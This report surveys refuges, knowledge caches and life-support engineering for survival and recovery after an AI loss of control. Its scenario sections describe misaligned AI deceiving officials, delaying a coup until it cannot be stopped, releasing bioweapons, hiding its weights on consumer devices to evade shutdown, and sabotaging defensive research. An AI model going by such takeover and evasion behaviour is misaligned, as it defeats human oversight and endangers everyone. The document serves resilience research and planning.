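# Refuges, Knowledge Caches and Preparedness for Recovery after AI Loss of Control

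## What refuges and recovery caches are

A refuge is a place designed or used to keep people alive through a global catastrophe so that they can help with recovery. Most of the research on refuges concerns nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. Some researchers now propose similar preparations for a loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI), an event in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The proposals assume that some people survive and keep some freedom to act.

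The preparations have four parts: shelters, archives, industry that runs off the network, and trained people.

Shelters would keep a group of people alive. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, described an underground settlement for about 150 people aged 18 to 40, as far as possible from any city, with a small nuclear reactor for power and indoor farms for food. It would always be occupied, with a new crew taking over every year or so. Archives would hold the technical knowledge survivors need. Jebari wanted practical manuals for making basic goods, and databases with as much of present science, technology and culture as possible.

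Industry off the network would consist of machine tools, workshops and power supplies behind an air gap, with no network connection through which AI systems could reach them. Jebari's settlement also had equipment for restarting industry, but he was writing about catastrophes in general and did not require an air gap. The last part is people who can use all this, because a manual is of limited help to someone who has never run a lathe. Jebari would have the residents practise gardening, medicine and mechanics. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, suggested staffing a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers instead.

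### Terms

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, defines a refuge as a place designed specifically both to survive a global catastrophe and to aid the recovery. A shelter only has to protect the people inside. By this standard, Switzerland's communal bunkers, which he says hold about four and a half months of food, are shelters.

Later work also counts places that were not designed as refuges. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) summarises a case study by the geographers Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who argued that China and Western Australia both served as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. Neither was built for this purpose, and China is not remote. The definition at the head of this section therefore covers places used or designed as refuges.

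A recovery cache is a store of knowledge, seeds, tools or machines that people set aside for survivors. It can be inside a refuge or at a separate site where nobody lives. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which protects crop seeds against nuclear war, asteroid strikes and climate change.

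### What loss of control means

This report follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, in defining loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This would require AI systems with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A person could create the propensity by instructing a system to break free, but the more common worry is misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

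The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

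Other definitions of loss of control are in use. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, quotes the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses nearly the same phrase and explicitly includes passively ceding control. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the term "poorly defined to date". On its broadest reading, it covers a chatbot that gets around a single guardrail, which doesn't call for a refuge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions a more useful approach, which grades cases by severity and persistence. Severity affects whether the people in a refuge survive, and persistence affects whether they can ever leave.

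The 2026 wording suits the question of recovery because it divides cases into two groups. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds a framework on this division.

Even when regaining control would involve extreme damage, people can still act. Gruetzemacher's sequence begins with containment, which cuts AI systems off from the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots they rely on. Neutralisation then removes the threat itself, since a system that is only contained may return when the restrictions lift. Recovery comes last. Both the AI systems and the efforts to stop them cause damage. In the gravest cases, he envisages an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could leave much of the world without electricity even if people regain control. He expects such a shutdown to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions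 of people.

Gruetzemacher proposes no response for cases where regaining control is impossible. He focuses instead on earlier work that would make regaining control possible, though extremely costly, such as fitting power plants with physical shutdown switches that no cyberattack can bypass. He adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since humanity could instead be permanently trapped in a dystopia or pushed to the margins. People might then survive for a long time in a well-built shelter, but it would not be a refuge, because there would be no recovery for them to help.

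### How the refuge proposal developed

The modern proposal dates from Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which is mainly about whether preventing extinction is cost-effective and uses asteroid impacts as its worked example. In a passage Beckstead later quoted, Matheny noted that governments had elaborate bunkers for their leaders, but he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge for humanity. He thought building one on Earth might be more cost-effective than building one in space. He adopted Hanson's figure of about 100 residents, citing genetic estimates that fewer than 100 founders originally populated the Americas and Polynesia. A hundred people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, which Matheny considered a small setback compared with extinction.

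Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, supplied the argument for when a refuge is worth having. He began with the observation that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law:

P(S > s) = k·s^(−α)

The left side is the chance that an event's severity S exceeds some level s. On the right, k is a constant and α measures how quickly events become rarer as severity increases. When α is below one, most of the expected harm comes from the few largest events. Hanson cites an α of 0.41 for deaths in wars.

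The case for refuges depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive an event large enough to threaten everybody. If they differ little, deaths rise with severity until they reach the whole population. There is almost no chance that only a handful survive, so a refuge makes no difference. But people may differ a great deal, because some live far away, have stockpiles, or are healthier or better armed. Hanson models this case with the formula 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, where D is the number of deaths, S is the event's severity and T is the total population. An event whose severity equals the whole population then kills half of it, and an event nine times as severe kills nine-tenths. Using this formula and numbers based on wars, he estimates a chance of about one in 500,000 per year that fewer than 100 people remain. In that case, extra supplies for a small group could decide whether the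 species continues.

The argument only partly carries over to AI. Distance and stockpiles help against fallout or a virus, which don't seek out survivors the way a hostile AI system could. If the system set out to kill everyone, the outcome would be closer to Hanson's all-or-nothing case, in which he saw little point in preparing refuges. If it was indifferent to a few scattered groups, the differences between people would matter again, much as they do in a nuclear war.

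Hanson also doubted the value of storing libraries, machines and seeds in a refuge, because 100 people cannot run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. The machines would soon break down and the books would teach skills that nobody could apply. He expected survivors to move from hunting to farming to industry as their ancestors had, and estimated that returning to present levels of population and productivity could take up to 20,000 years. Jebari in effect disagreed, though he did not name Hanson. He thought survivors would need tools to restart industry quickly because earlier generations had already used up the coal and oil that are easy to reach. The two positions rest on different guesses about how many people would survive, since a cache of industrial knowledge would be of little use to 100 people but much more useful to a million.

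Jebari also argued for building refuges without knowing which catastrophe they would protect against. He borrowed the idea of safety barriers from engineering, where designers assume that a system will fail in some way they have not foreseen and put independent barriers between the failure and the harm. He insisted that refuges be permanently occupied, because people fleeing to one could bring in a slow-acting germ. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) expanded his sketch into a list of design qualities, with independence from the Earth's surface as the highest standard.

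### Beckstead's three conditions

Beckstead, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, took the proposals of Matheny, Hanson and Jebari and checked them against a long list of possible catastrophes. Building a refuge, he argued, is a bet on three things at once:

1. A global catastrophe happens.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover, when others outside could not do so without them.

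If any of these conditions fails, the special case for a refuge disappears. He set aside how likely the catastrophes were and asked which would meet the second and third conditions if they happened. Two of his categories have names that recur throughout the subject. Overkill covers catastrophes too destructive for a refuge to survive, which fail the second condition. Underkill covers catastrophes too limited for recovery to need a refuge, which fail the third.

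| Category | Beckstead's examples | What a refuge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology, some physics disasters | Little or nothing, since the people inside would die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing essential, since enough people and resources remain outside |
| Very long-term environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Little, since the damage outlasts the stay |
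| Intense destruction with sole survivors | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs (nuclear weapons built for long-lasting fallout) | Perhaps the survival of the species, though he doubts that such an event would kill everyone else |
| Global food crisis | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war | Isolation from the struggle over the remaining food |
| Social collapse | Extreme pandemics or wars | A coordinated group with food, tools and skills in one place |

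Runaway AI therefore falls into the worst category. Beckstead covers it and alien invasion together in two sentences, reasoning that both involve very powerful hostile forces, which "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He does not discuss how an AI system would find a hidden group, why it would try, or what might follow if people stopped it halfway. His judgement is hard to dispute for an all-powerful and hostile AI. But it does not settle the extremely costly cases in the 2026 definition, in which people regain control after great damage and the aftermath may look more like the food crises and social collapses lower in the table. The following sections examine his judgement part by part, starting with the kinds of loss of control that would leave anyone alive to shelter.

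A refuge would not necessarily make a difference even in a disaster outside the overkill category. In the food crises and collapses that Beckstead thought most promising for refuges, farmers, survivalists and isolated peoples would also survive, so a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's remaining people, food and skills. Any benefit would have to come from its isolation or from having organised people and supplies in one place.

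### Research on responding to AI loss of control

Since 2025, several institutes have begun planning for what to do after a loss of control of AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, recommends a shared definition of loss of control, common criteria for detecting it, clear rules for when a developer should raise the alarm, and rapid, flexible containment measures. None of its listed recommendations concerns refuges, shelters or archives.

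Gruetzemacher surveys the rest of this young field. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published a playbook that sorts losses of control by type. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced a method for modelling the threat and a study of gaps in the UK government's arrangements. Another RAND paper examined drastic ways of stopping a rogue AI, including an internet shutdown and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Gruetzemacher doesn't mention refuges when describing these works either.

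Gruetzemacher comes closest. He treats recovery as an indispensable step, calls for food supplies that would hold up during an infrastructure shutdown, and doubts that existing plans for continuity of government (the arrangements that keep a state's leadership working after an attack) would cope with a crisis on that scale. But he proposes no refuge, and no store of knowledge or machines for survivors. He suggests that few people have worked on the aftermath because many assumed a real loss of control would be unmanageable. Beckstead had made much the same assumption in his work on refuges when he classed runaway AI as overkill, and research on refuges and research on AI loss of control have rarely drawn on each other since.

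## Which losses of control a refuge could help with

Beckstead classes runaway AI as overkill because he assumes that the AI would keep acting against survivors and would have machines able to reach them. Both assumptions would hold in some losses of control, but only one or neither would hold in others.

| Scenario | Does the AI keep acting against survivors? | Can its machines reach them? | Who would survive anyway? | What could a refuge add? |
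|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile system with its own industry | Yes | Yes, and it can build more | Nobody for long | Some delay at most |
| Engineered pandemic without a follow-up | No | No, or it does not use them | Isolated people and those the disease spares | An uninfected group with supplies and skills, if it was sealed off before the release |
| Robots that it cannot replace or power for long | Yes | Only at first | People far from anything the AI needs | Protection until the machines fail, then organised help |
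| Network or power shutdown ordered by people | No, while the shutdown works | No | Most people at first, with many then at risk from hunger, thirst and lack of medicine | Recovery caches, industry off the network and trained people, but little from sealed living space |
| AI in control that ignores remote groups | No | Yes | Remote groups, while the Earth stays livable | Longer survival, but no recovery unless the AI's control ends |
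| Gradual loss without an attack | No | It has no need to | Everyone, at least at first | Practical skills that others have lost |

### A hostile system with its own industry

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about the coming years with two endings, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company builds a misaligned system called Agent-5, which wins the trust of officials by giving them excellent advice. During 2028 the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where AI systems plan the factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month. The two countries' AI systems then agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which pursues the AI systems' goals instead of either country's.

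By 2030 the factories have run out of room, and the remaining people are in the way. Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

A refuge would help almost not at all if an AI permanently controlled the planet's industry. A better-hidden shelter might last longer, but the people inside could not rebuild civilisation.

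The attack succeeds because Agent-5 first spends two and a half years gaining influence and factories. It could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but it waits because people could probably still "pull the plug". An AI system that moved sooner would have far fewer machines. One might still do so, since a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks, according to Gruetzemacher. Such a premature attempt would probably leave many more survivors than the race ending does. Kokotajlo and colleagues present their story as one of many possible futures, and say their uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026.

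### An engineered pandemic without a follow-up

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted most of this story for the sake of argument but disputed its last step. He objected to the assumption that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He thought several technologies already in development would make it much harder for the AI to wipe out humanity cleanly.

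Buterin guesses that a combination of defences could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut it by a factor of four, tests that tell people at once that they are infected by another three, and a modest boost to the immune defences of the airways by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give 18. Constant genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment would also make it hard for a silent pathogen to reach the whole world unnoticed. These are rough guesses, and Buterin calls his arguments speculative.

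The defences would also work only if three conditions held. Local authorities outside the AI's control would have to run physical security, including protection against germs and drones. The AI would have to be unable to hack all of those defences at once. And it could not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wanted to prepare. Buterin concedes that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. His figures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules).

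Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion thread about the essay, agreed that the real event would probably be less clean than the story, which he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep short and simple. He could imagine "a messy war", but he doubted that anyone would build the defences. If all the strongest AI systems are misaligned, they will be doing the research, and they could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. Tom Davidson replied in the same thread that people might catch this by asking human experts for their own list of promising ideas. Kokotajlo did not think enough people would agree on what the gaps meant. The disagreement depends on whether a trustworthy AI of nearly equal ability would exist at the time.

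RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to do harm). According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that they did not find extinction plausible unless somebody intended it. The report did not estimate how likely an AI is to try.

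One difficulty is that a pathogen that killed 9,999 of every 10,000 people would still leave about 800,000 alive in a world of eight billion. That is thousands of times more people than any proposed refuge would hold. But the survivors would be scattered, and most would have no electricity or medical care. A refuge could add an organised group in one place with food and tools.

The AI might stop there because it had no further interest in the survivors, or because it could not go on. A system that still relied on human workers for electricity and repairs would disable itself by killing them. In either case, most of the research on pandemic refuges would apply.

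The main difference is that an AI could design the pathogen to spread unnoticed, which makes Jebari's worry that people could carry a slow-acting germ into a refuge much more serious. Keeping the refuge permanently occupied only partly solves this, because each new crew would first need a long quarantine elsewhere.

### Robots that the AI cannot replace

A hostile, well-armed AI system might still be unable to sustain a war. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI needs all five of the things that containment would cut off, including data centres and robots, to operate globally, though some of them might be enough to keep it going in one region. If an AI seized many drones and other robots but had no factories that run without human workers, it could not replace the machines that broke down.

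Survival would largely depend on how long people could wait. If the AI lost a tenth of its remaining robots each month, about 62 per cent would still be working after four and a half months, which is how long the food in Switzerland's communal bunkers lasts. After two years, 8 per cent would be left. The monthly rate is invented for illustration, but at a rate like this, a shelter stocked for one season could run out of food while the threat was still serious. People in areas with nothing the AI needed might survive without any shelter. A refuge would matter most to people in places the AI attacked, and afterwards to everyone who needed the tools and skills inside.

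Gruetzemacher proposes a safeguard that would shorten the wait. To keep operating, autonomous robots would need regular cryptographic permission from infrastructure that people control. The check would be built into the hardware, where software could not override it. If people stopped issuing permission, the robots would stop within a known time, so planners would know how much food a refuge should store. This only works if the people who issue the permission remain free to withhold it.

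A shortage of robots may also limit an AI less than it seems. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI in control could order some people to kill the others, or ask a small group to make weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed little technology. Survivors in a refuge would therefore have to outlast the AI's human helpers as well as its machines, and those helpers can grow food and repair equipment.

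### When people cause the collapse

People might also bring down their own infrastructure to stop an AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics over a wide area, and specialised AI software to fight the rogue system. In principle, a single country could take such measures at short notice.

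Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much damage they do. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts data centres, networks and robots more widely, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power and factories. Even a Class 1 response could be severe, because supply chains could fail if the digital systems they rely on were down for days. He would reserve Class 2 for when people are about to lose control of their future.

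A small number of officials would probably decide whether to cut the power. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four sessions of an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials might hesitate to cut the power if they expected the blackout to kill a large part of the population.

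Gruetzemacher's answer is to prepare infrastructure and institutions beforehand, and he distinguishes two forms of resilience.

Some safeguards aim to keep a loss of control from becoming irreversible. Engineers would base them on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get around, leaving it with only unreliable methods such as persuading people. The permission system for robots is one example. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that defences that stopped an AI from doing harm would also protect against a rogue state or company that used an obedient AI to seize power.

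Resilience to containment measures limits the harm that the shutdown itself does. It includes food and medical supplies, backup power and plans for governing during the emergency. Gruetzemacher also claims that both forms would deter an AI from attempting a takeover.

Refuges and recovery caches would help most with surviving the measures used to contain an AI, such as a shutdown. While a shutdown works, the AI cannot hunt anyone, and people are in danger because they lack food, clean water, medicine, heat and electricity. Stores and hand-operated equipment can partly replace these. Enough people would also remain to use what was stored, which answers Hanson's doubt that a refuge of 100 people could make use of machines.

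Preparation could also help before a shutdown begins. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they believe people can survive it. A stock of food or spare parts might therefore help stop an AI that would otherwise have taken permanent control. In a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, by contrast, supplies help only after the disaster.

The case for a sealed settlement is much weaker. With billions of people alive outside, a refuge for 150 would make little difference to recovery, so this scenario is close to Beckstead's underkill category. Preparation would have to work on a national scale. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. But he says no state has acted on their findings.

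The emergency could also last much longer than the original attack. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might hide pieces of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on consumer devices. A small program would follow the news and restart the AI when people began to lift the restrictions. The safest course would be to keep the networks off indefinitely, or to replace them along with the computers attached to them. He doubts anyone would do this unless the damage were close to existential. If they did, people might go years with electricity but no internet, and they would need manuals and control software that had never been on the old network.

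### An AI in control that ignores remote groups

An AI that took control of the world might leave a few distant groups alone because they did not get in its way, but it could still kill them by accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. Such an AI would not need to be generally more intelligent than people. A virus can destroy a large organism as a side effect of copying itself, and machines that replicated too quickly for people to intervene could destroy humanity in the same way.

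Humans need many things to survive, including oxygen, liquid water, a narrow range of temperatures and complex food, while machines can operate under the sea, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger argue that any particular change that would make the Earth unlivable is improbable, but that so many are possible that the chance of at least one is much higher. In *AI 2027*, something like this is already under way before the attack, as solar panels and factories spread over prairies and icecaps and the robot economy grows too fast to avoid pollution.

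A refuge with surface independence, which can run without air, food, water or power from outside, would keep its occupants alive for longer. But people cannot stop a prepotent AI, so the refuge could help recovery only if the AI's control ended for some other reason, such as the AI breaking down. Critch and Krueger accept that the Earth could stay livable if the people who built the AI took enough care. Remote farmers and islanders would then survive too, and the refuge would again add little.

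### A gradual loss without an attack

In a passive loss of control, there may never be a moment when anyone would enter a shelter. Gruetzemacher describes a version he calls slow capture, in which institutions depend increasingly on AI over several years while human skills fade and oversight weakens. In the end, people may have lost control of infrastructure or be unable to agree to switch the systems off. He counts this as accidental because no AI system needs to intend it.

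Some researchers consider gradual disempowerment as dangerous as a sudden takeover. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who has co-written work on the subject says that AI could make humanity powerless and then extinct, quickly or gradually, and that this may be more likely than not. The researcher considers all other resilience efforts meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

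The criticism is largely right for refuges. While life outside remains comfortable, a sealed community has nothing to recover from. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, most diseases are cured, poverty ends and people receive a generous basic income in the year before the attack. Critch and Krueger also describe a path to extinction in which people could save themselves at every step but never do, and a shelter does not change that.

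Trained people might help if slow capture happens because nobody remembers how to manage without AI. Workers who can still run a water plant or a power station by hand would make it less disruptive to turn the AI systems off. They would need to practise in the plants that everyone relies on, since a remote settlement could not keep a city's water running.

### Is a superintelligence always overkill?

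Many would expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, to defeat any refuge. Abram Demski argued in the thread on Buterin's essay that its way of killing people would probably be more effective than any specific plan people can think of. Showing that one plan would fail therefore proves little. The same applies to hidden shelters, since their designers can only prepare for the methods they know. But the claim that a superintelligence would defeat any refuge also depends on assumptions about its motive, its reach and the effort needed to kill the last survivors.

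To wipe out the people in a refuge, an AI would have to want everyone dead, or want something that would make the whole Earth unlivable. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills people because they obstruct its expansion, which gives it little reason to hunt for a hundred people under a mountain. However, its predecessor Agent-5 aims to eliminate potential threats. An AI with that goal would be more likely to target a group with machine tools and a plan to rebuild industrial society than a fishing village. The tools and plans that make a shelter a refuge could therefore give an AI more reason to destroy it.

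An AI needs more than intelligence to harm people in a sealed bunker. It needs drones, human helpers or some way to make the surroundings deadly. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, getting that far takes years of industrial growth, most of it with government approval. Gruetzemacher's proposals assume that physical and mathematical limits apply to a superintelligence as they do to anything else, and that people can use those limits to keep it from controlling power stations and robots.

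The premise about the effort required is the easiest to defend. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that the AI would not need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control and the AI would have billions of years to act. Over that much time, even a weak motive might be enough, and an AI that could not reach a shelter at first could later build machines to do so.

But this argument assumes that the AI's control is permanent. While people can still win, the AI has limited time, and any drones it sends after a hidden group are unavailable to defend its own data centres and power supply. The argument for overkill therefore applies to a superintelligence that has already won and wants no survivors, but not while people can still regain control.

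## Keeping a group alive in isolation

While people outside try to regain control, the occupants of a shelter have to survive without their help, perhaps for one season or for many years. They need air, water, food and power, and they have to get rid of heat, treat illness, repair machines and live with one another. These needs are the same in every catastrophe, so studies of space settlements and nuclear shelters also apply to an AI attack.

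Baum and colleagues list ten qualities that a refuge should have. It should be isolated from the catastrophe, secret, self-sufficient and always occupied. People should be able to reach it, want to live there and find it pleasant enough to stay. The occupants should be able to monitor the outside world, include enough founders to repopulate it, and have seeds, tools and libraries to help them. Some of these qualities conflict, since a refuge that many people can reach is hard to keep secret.

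One proposed gold standard for refuges is surface independence, which a refuge can achieve underground, underwater or in space. It was meant to protect against the catastrophe itself and hostile survivors. An AI adversary adds another reason for it, because the AI could find, block or cut any air intake or power cable that reaches the surface. Today's military submarines stay independent of the surface for only three to four months.

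A refuge sealed for ten years with 100 people, the number Hanson and Matheny used, would need about 1,825 tonnes of supplies if each person used 5 kg a day and recycled nothing.

### Air and water

An adult uses about 0.84 kg of oxygen and breathes out about 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day, according to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a Jet Propulsion Laboratory study of space settlements. Carbon dioxide is the more urgent problem because, in a sealed space with 100 cubic metres per person, it would rise to ten times its outdoor level in about 16 hours, while oxygen would take nearly five days to fall by a seventh. A tank of oxygen therefore cannot replace the machines that remove carbon dioxide, which must run almost all the time.

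Over ten years the 100 people would breathe about 307 tonnes of oxygen, more than the weight of their food. Machines can make the oxygen by splitting water with electricity.

Turyshev allows 4 kg of water per person per day for drinking and washing, or 1,460 tonnes in the example. The International Space Station recovers about 98 per cent of the water it collects. At that rate the refuge would lose 29 tonnes in ten years, so recycling would remove most of the weight of supplies.

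Water recycling depends on machines that break down. A tank can hold untreated water while the plant is stopped, but the plant must then have enough spare capacity to clear the backlog. Turyshev calculates that a plant that stops for ten days in every 35 must be able to process 1.4 times the normal flow. With less capacity, any tank would eventually overflow.

### Stored food or grown food

One hundred people each eating 0.6 kg of dry rice a day, or roughly 2,100 kcal, would need about 219 tonnes for ten years. Rice alone would make them ill, so beans, oil and vitamins would have to replace some of it. Baum and colleagues warn that stored food could take up much of a refuge, but the rice in this example would fill a room ten metres square and just under three metres high, which seems manageable.

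Growing food under lamps takes far more space and power. A diet of 2,100 kcal a day is an average of 102 watts:

2,100 × 4,184 joules ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 102 watts

For each person, Turyshev's farm has 50 square metres of crops, uses an average of 6.67 kW for lighting and yields 2,500 kcal a day, so 1.82 per cent of the lighting electricity becomes food energy. At that efficiency, a smaller diet of 102 watts (about 2,100 kcal a day) takes 5.6 kW of lighting per person, or 560 kW for 100 people. Scaled to the same diet, the dehumidifiers that remove the plants' water vapour would use another 180 kW.

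The farm would also need constant attention. In one of Turyshev's examples, the humidity in a growing area rises from 60 to 80 per cent about seven minutes after the condensers fail. He allows 120 days to replace a lost crop, and 100 people would need about 7 tonnes of dry food in reserve to last that long.

Growing food may not save weight over ten years. Turyshev assumes 3 tonnes of cultivation equipment per person, replaced every 20 years or so, while ten years of rice weighs 2.2 tonnes per person. His figure is a planning assumption for space hardware, with a range of 1 to 5 tonnes, and a farm in a cave might use heavier or simpler equipment. At 3 tonnes, replacing worn-out equipment would take about 150 kg per person per year, not far below the 219 kg of rice that the farm would replace.

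Baum and colleagues favour making food chemically because it uses less energy than photosynthesis. García Martínez, Alvarado and colleagues examined one method in *Chemical synthesis of food from CO2 for space missions and food resilience* (2021). The method uses electricity to turn exhaled carbon dioxide into formic acid and then formaldehyde, which further reactions turn into sugars or glycerol, a sweet syrup. They estimated that 10 to 21 per cent of the electricity would end up as food energy. At that efficiency, the refuge would need only about 50 to 100 kW to make its food.

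No working pilot plant was known, and some of the steps remain unproven. The sugar route produces a mixture that includes mirror-image sugars people cannot digest, and animals that ate the mixture lost weight and died early. Glycerol is safer, and people can eat up to about 5 g per kilogram of body weight a day. That covers roughly 70 per cent of an average person's calories but supplies no protein or vitamins.

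Microbes could fill part of that gap. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of turning carbon dioxide into food and found that synthetic fats and bacteria that feed on hydrogen were the most efficient, at 10 per cent or more. The bacteria were also more nutritious. Hann, Overa and colleagues used electricity to make acetate from carbon dioxide, then grew yeast, an edible fungus and algae on it in the dark. These methods would suit a refuge if they worked for years without outside help, but nobody has shown that they do. Until someone does, stored food is the safer choice for a stay of about ten years.

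### Power and waste heat

Besides food, Turyshev allows about 3 kW per person for cleaning water, cleaning and circulating air, cooking, medical care and computers. Supplying 100 people with this power, 300 kW in total, for ten years would take roughly 5,500 tonnes of diesel, about 25 times the weight of the rice, and the engines would need outside air. A sealed refuge therefore needs a nuclear reactor, such as the one Jebari proposed, or another power source that doesn't burn fuel.

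Nearly all the electricity turns into heat inside the refuge, and the reactor produces more heat than electricity. The table assumes that the reactor converts a third of its heat into electricity, as large nuclear stations do, but a small reactor might convert less.

| Source of food for 100 people | Food brought in for ten years | Electricity for all purposes | Heat to remove, including the reactor's | Groundwater flow needed if it warms by 10 °C |
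|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rice | 219 tonnes | 300 kW | 0.9 MW | 22 litres a second |
| Chemical synthesis at 10 per cent efficiency | Protein, vitamins and a reserve | 400 kW | 1.2 MW | 29 litres a second |
| Crops under lamps | A 7-tonne reserve | 1,040 kW | 3.1 MW | 75 litres a second |

These totals are rough. Turyshev estimates that a settlement with crops grown under lamps needs 11.8 kW of electricity per person, but the figure ranges from 7.3 to 27.2 kW depending on crop area and lamp strength.

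Baum and colleagues suggest carrying a refuge's heat away through a network of pipes in the surrounding rock, into flowing groundwater or into glacier ice. Digging deeper makes cooling harder, since rock warms by about 25 °C per kilometre. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, consider bunkers deeper than a kilometre extremely difficult, because the rock there may already be at 40 °C or more. They add that the cooling systems of most land reactors conflict with a refuge's need to be independent of the surface.

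Doubling the length of a stay on stored food requires another 219 tonnes of rice but does not increase the rate of heat production. Growing crops removes the fixed date when the food runs out but produces more than three times as much heat. The occupants could eat stored food while the danger was greatest and turn on the crop lamps later, which would make particular sense if the AI might search for the heat.

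### Medicine and spare parts

Even uncommon illnesses matter in a group of 100. A condition that strikes one person in a thousand each year has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten years.

Medicines and tests may not last that long. Turyshev cites a review of the space station's medicines in 2023 that found shelf-life records for 91 of them, 54 of which had a labelled life of at most three years. Medicines don't stop working on their expiry date, but nobody can be sure how well they would work after ten years. The station's portable blood analyser needed refrigerated cartridges that lasted six months, regular software updates and an access code. A refuge could not get new cartridges, and one hiding from an AI could not safely connect the device to the internet for updates. Planners would need instruments that work indefinitely offline.

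Turyshev gives a method for calculating how many spares a refuge needs for any type of machine. If a refuge has 20 pumps that each fail about once in 30 years, it should expect 3.3 failures in five years, and eight spares would be enough with more than 99 per cent probability. Over ten years it would need 13. If the occupants can repair a pump within about five weeks, they need only one spare, so a workshop may be more useful than a large storeroom. The method assumes that pumps fail independently, so it would not hold if they shared a design or software fault.

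Someone also has to run the equipment. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, because everyone needs sleep and time off. Ten posts would require half the refuge's population.

### Trials of sealed habitats

Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona, was the most ambitious attempt to seal people in with the plants that fed them. Eight people entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from about 21 to 14 per cent of the air, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide, which the building's concrete absorbed before plants could turn it back into oxygen. The designers had missed this, and a refuge built from new materials could have a similar fault that appears only after a year.

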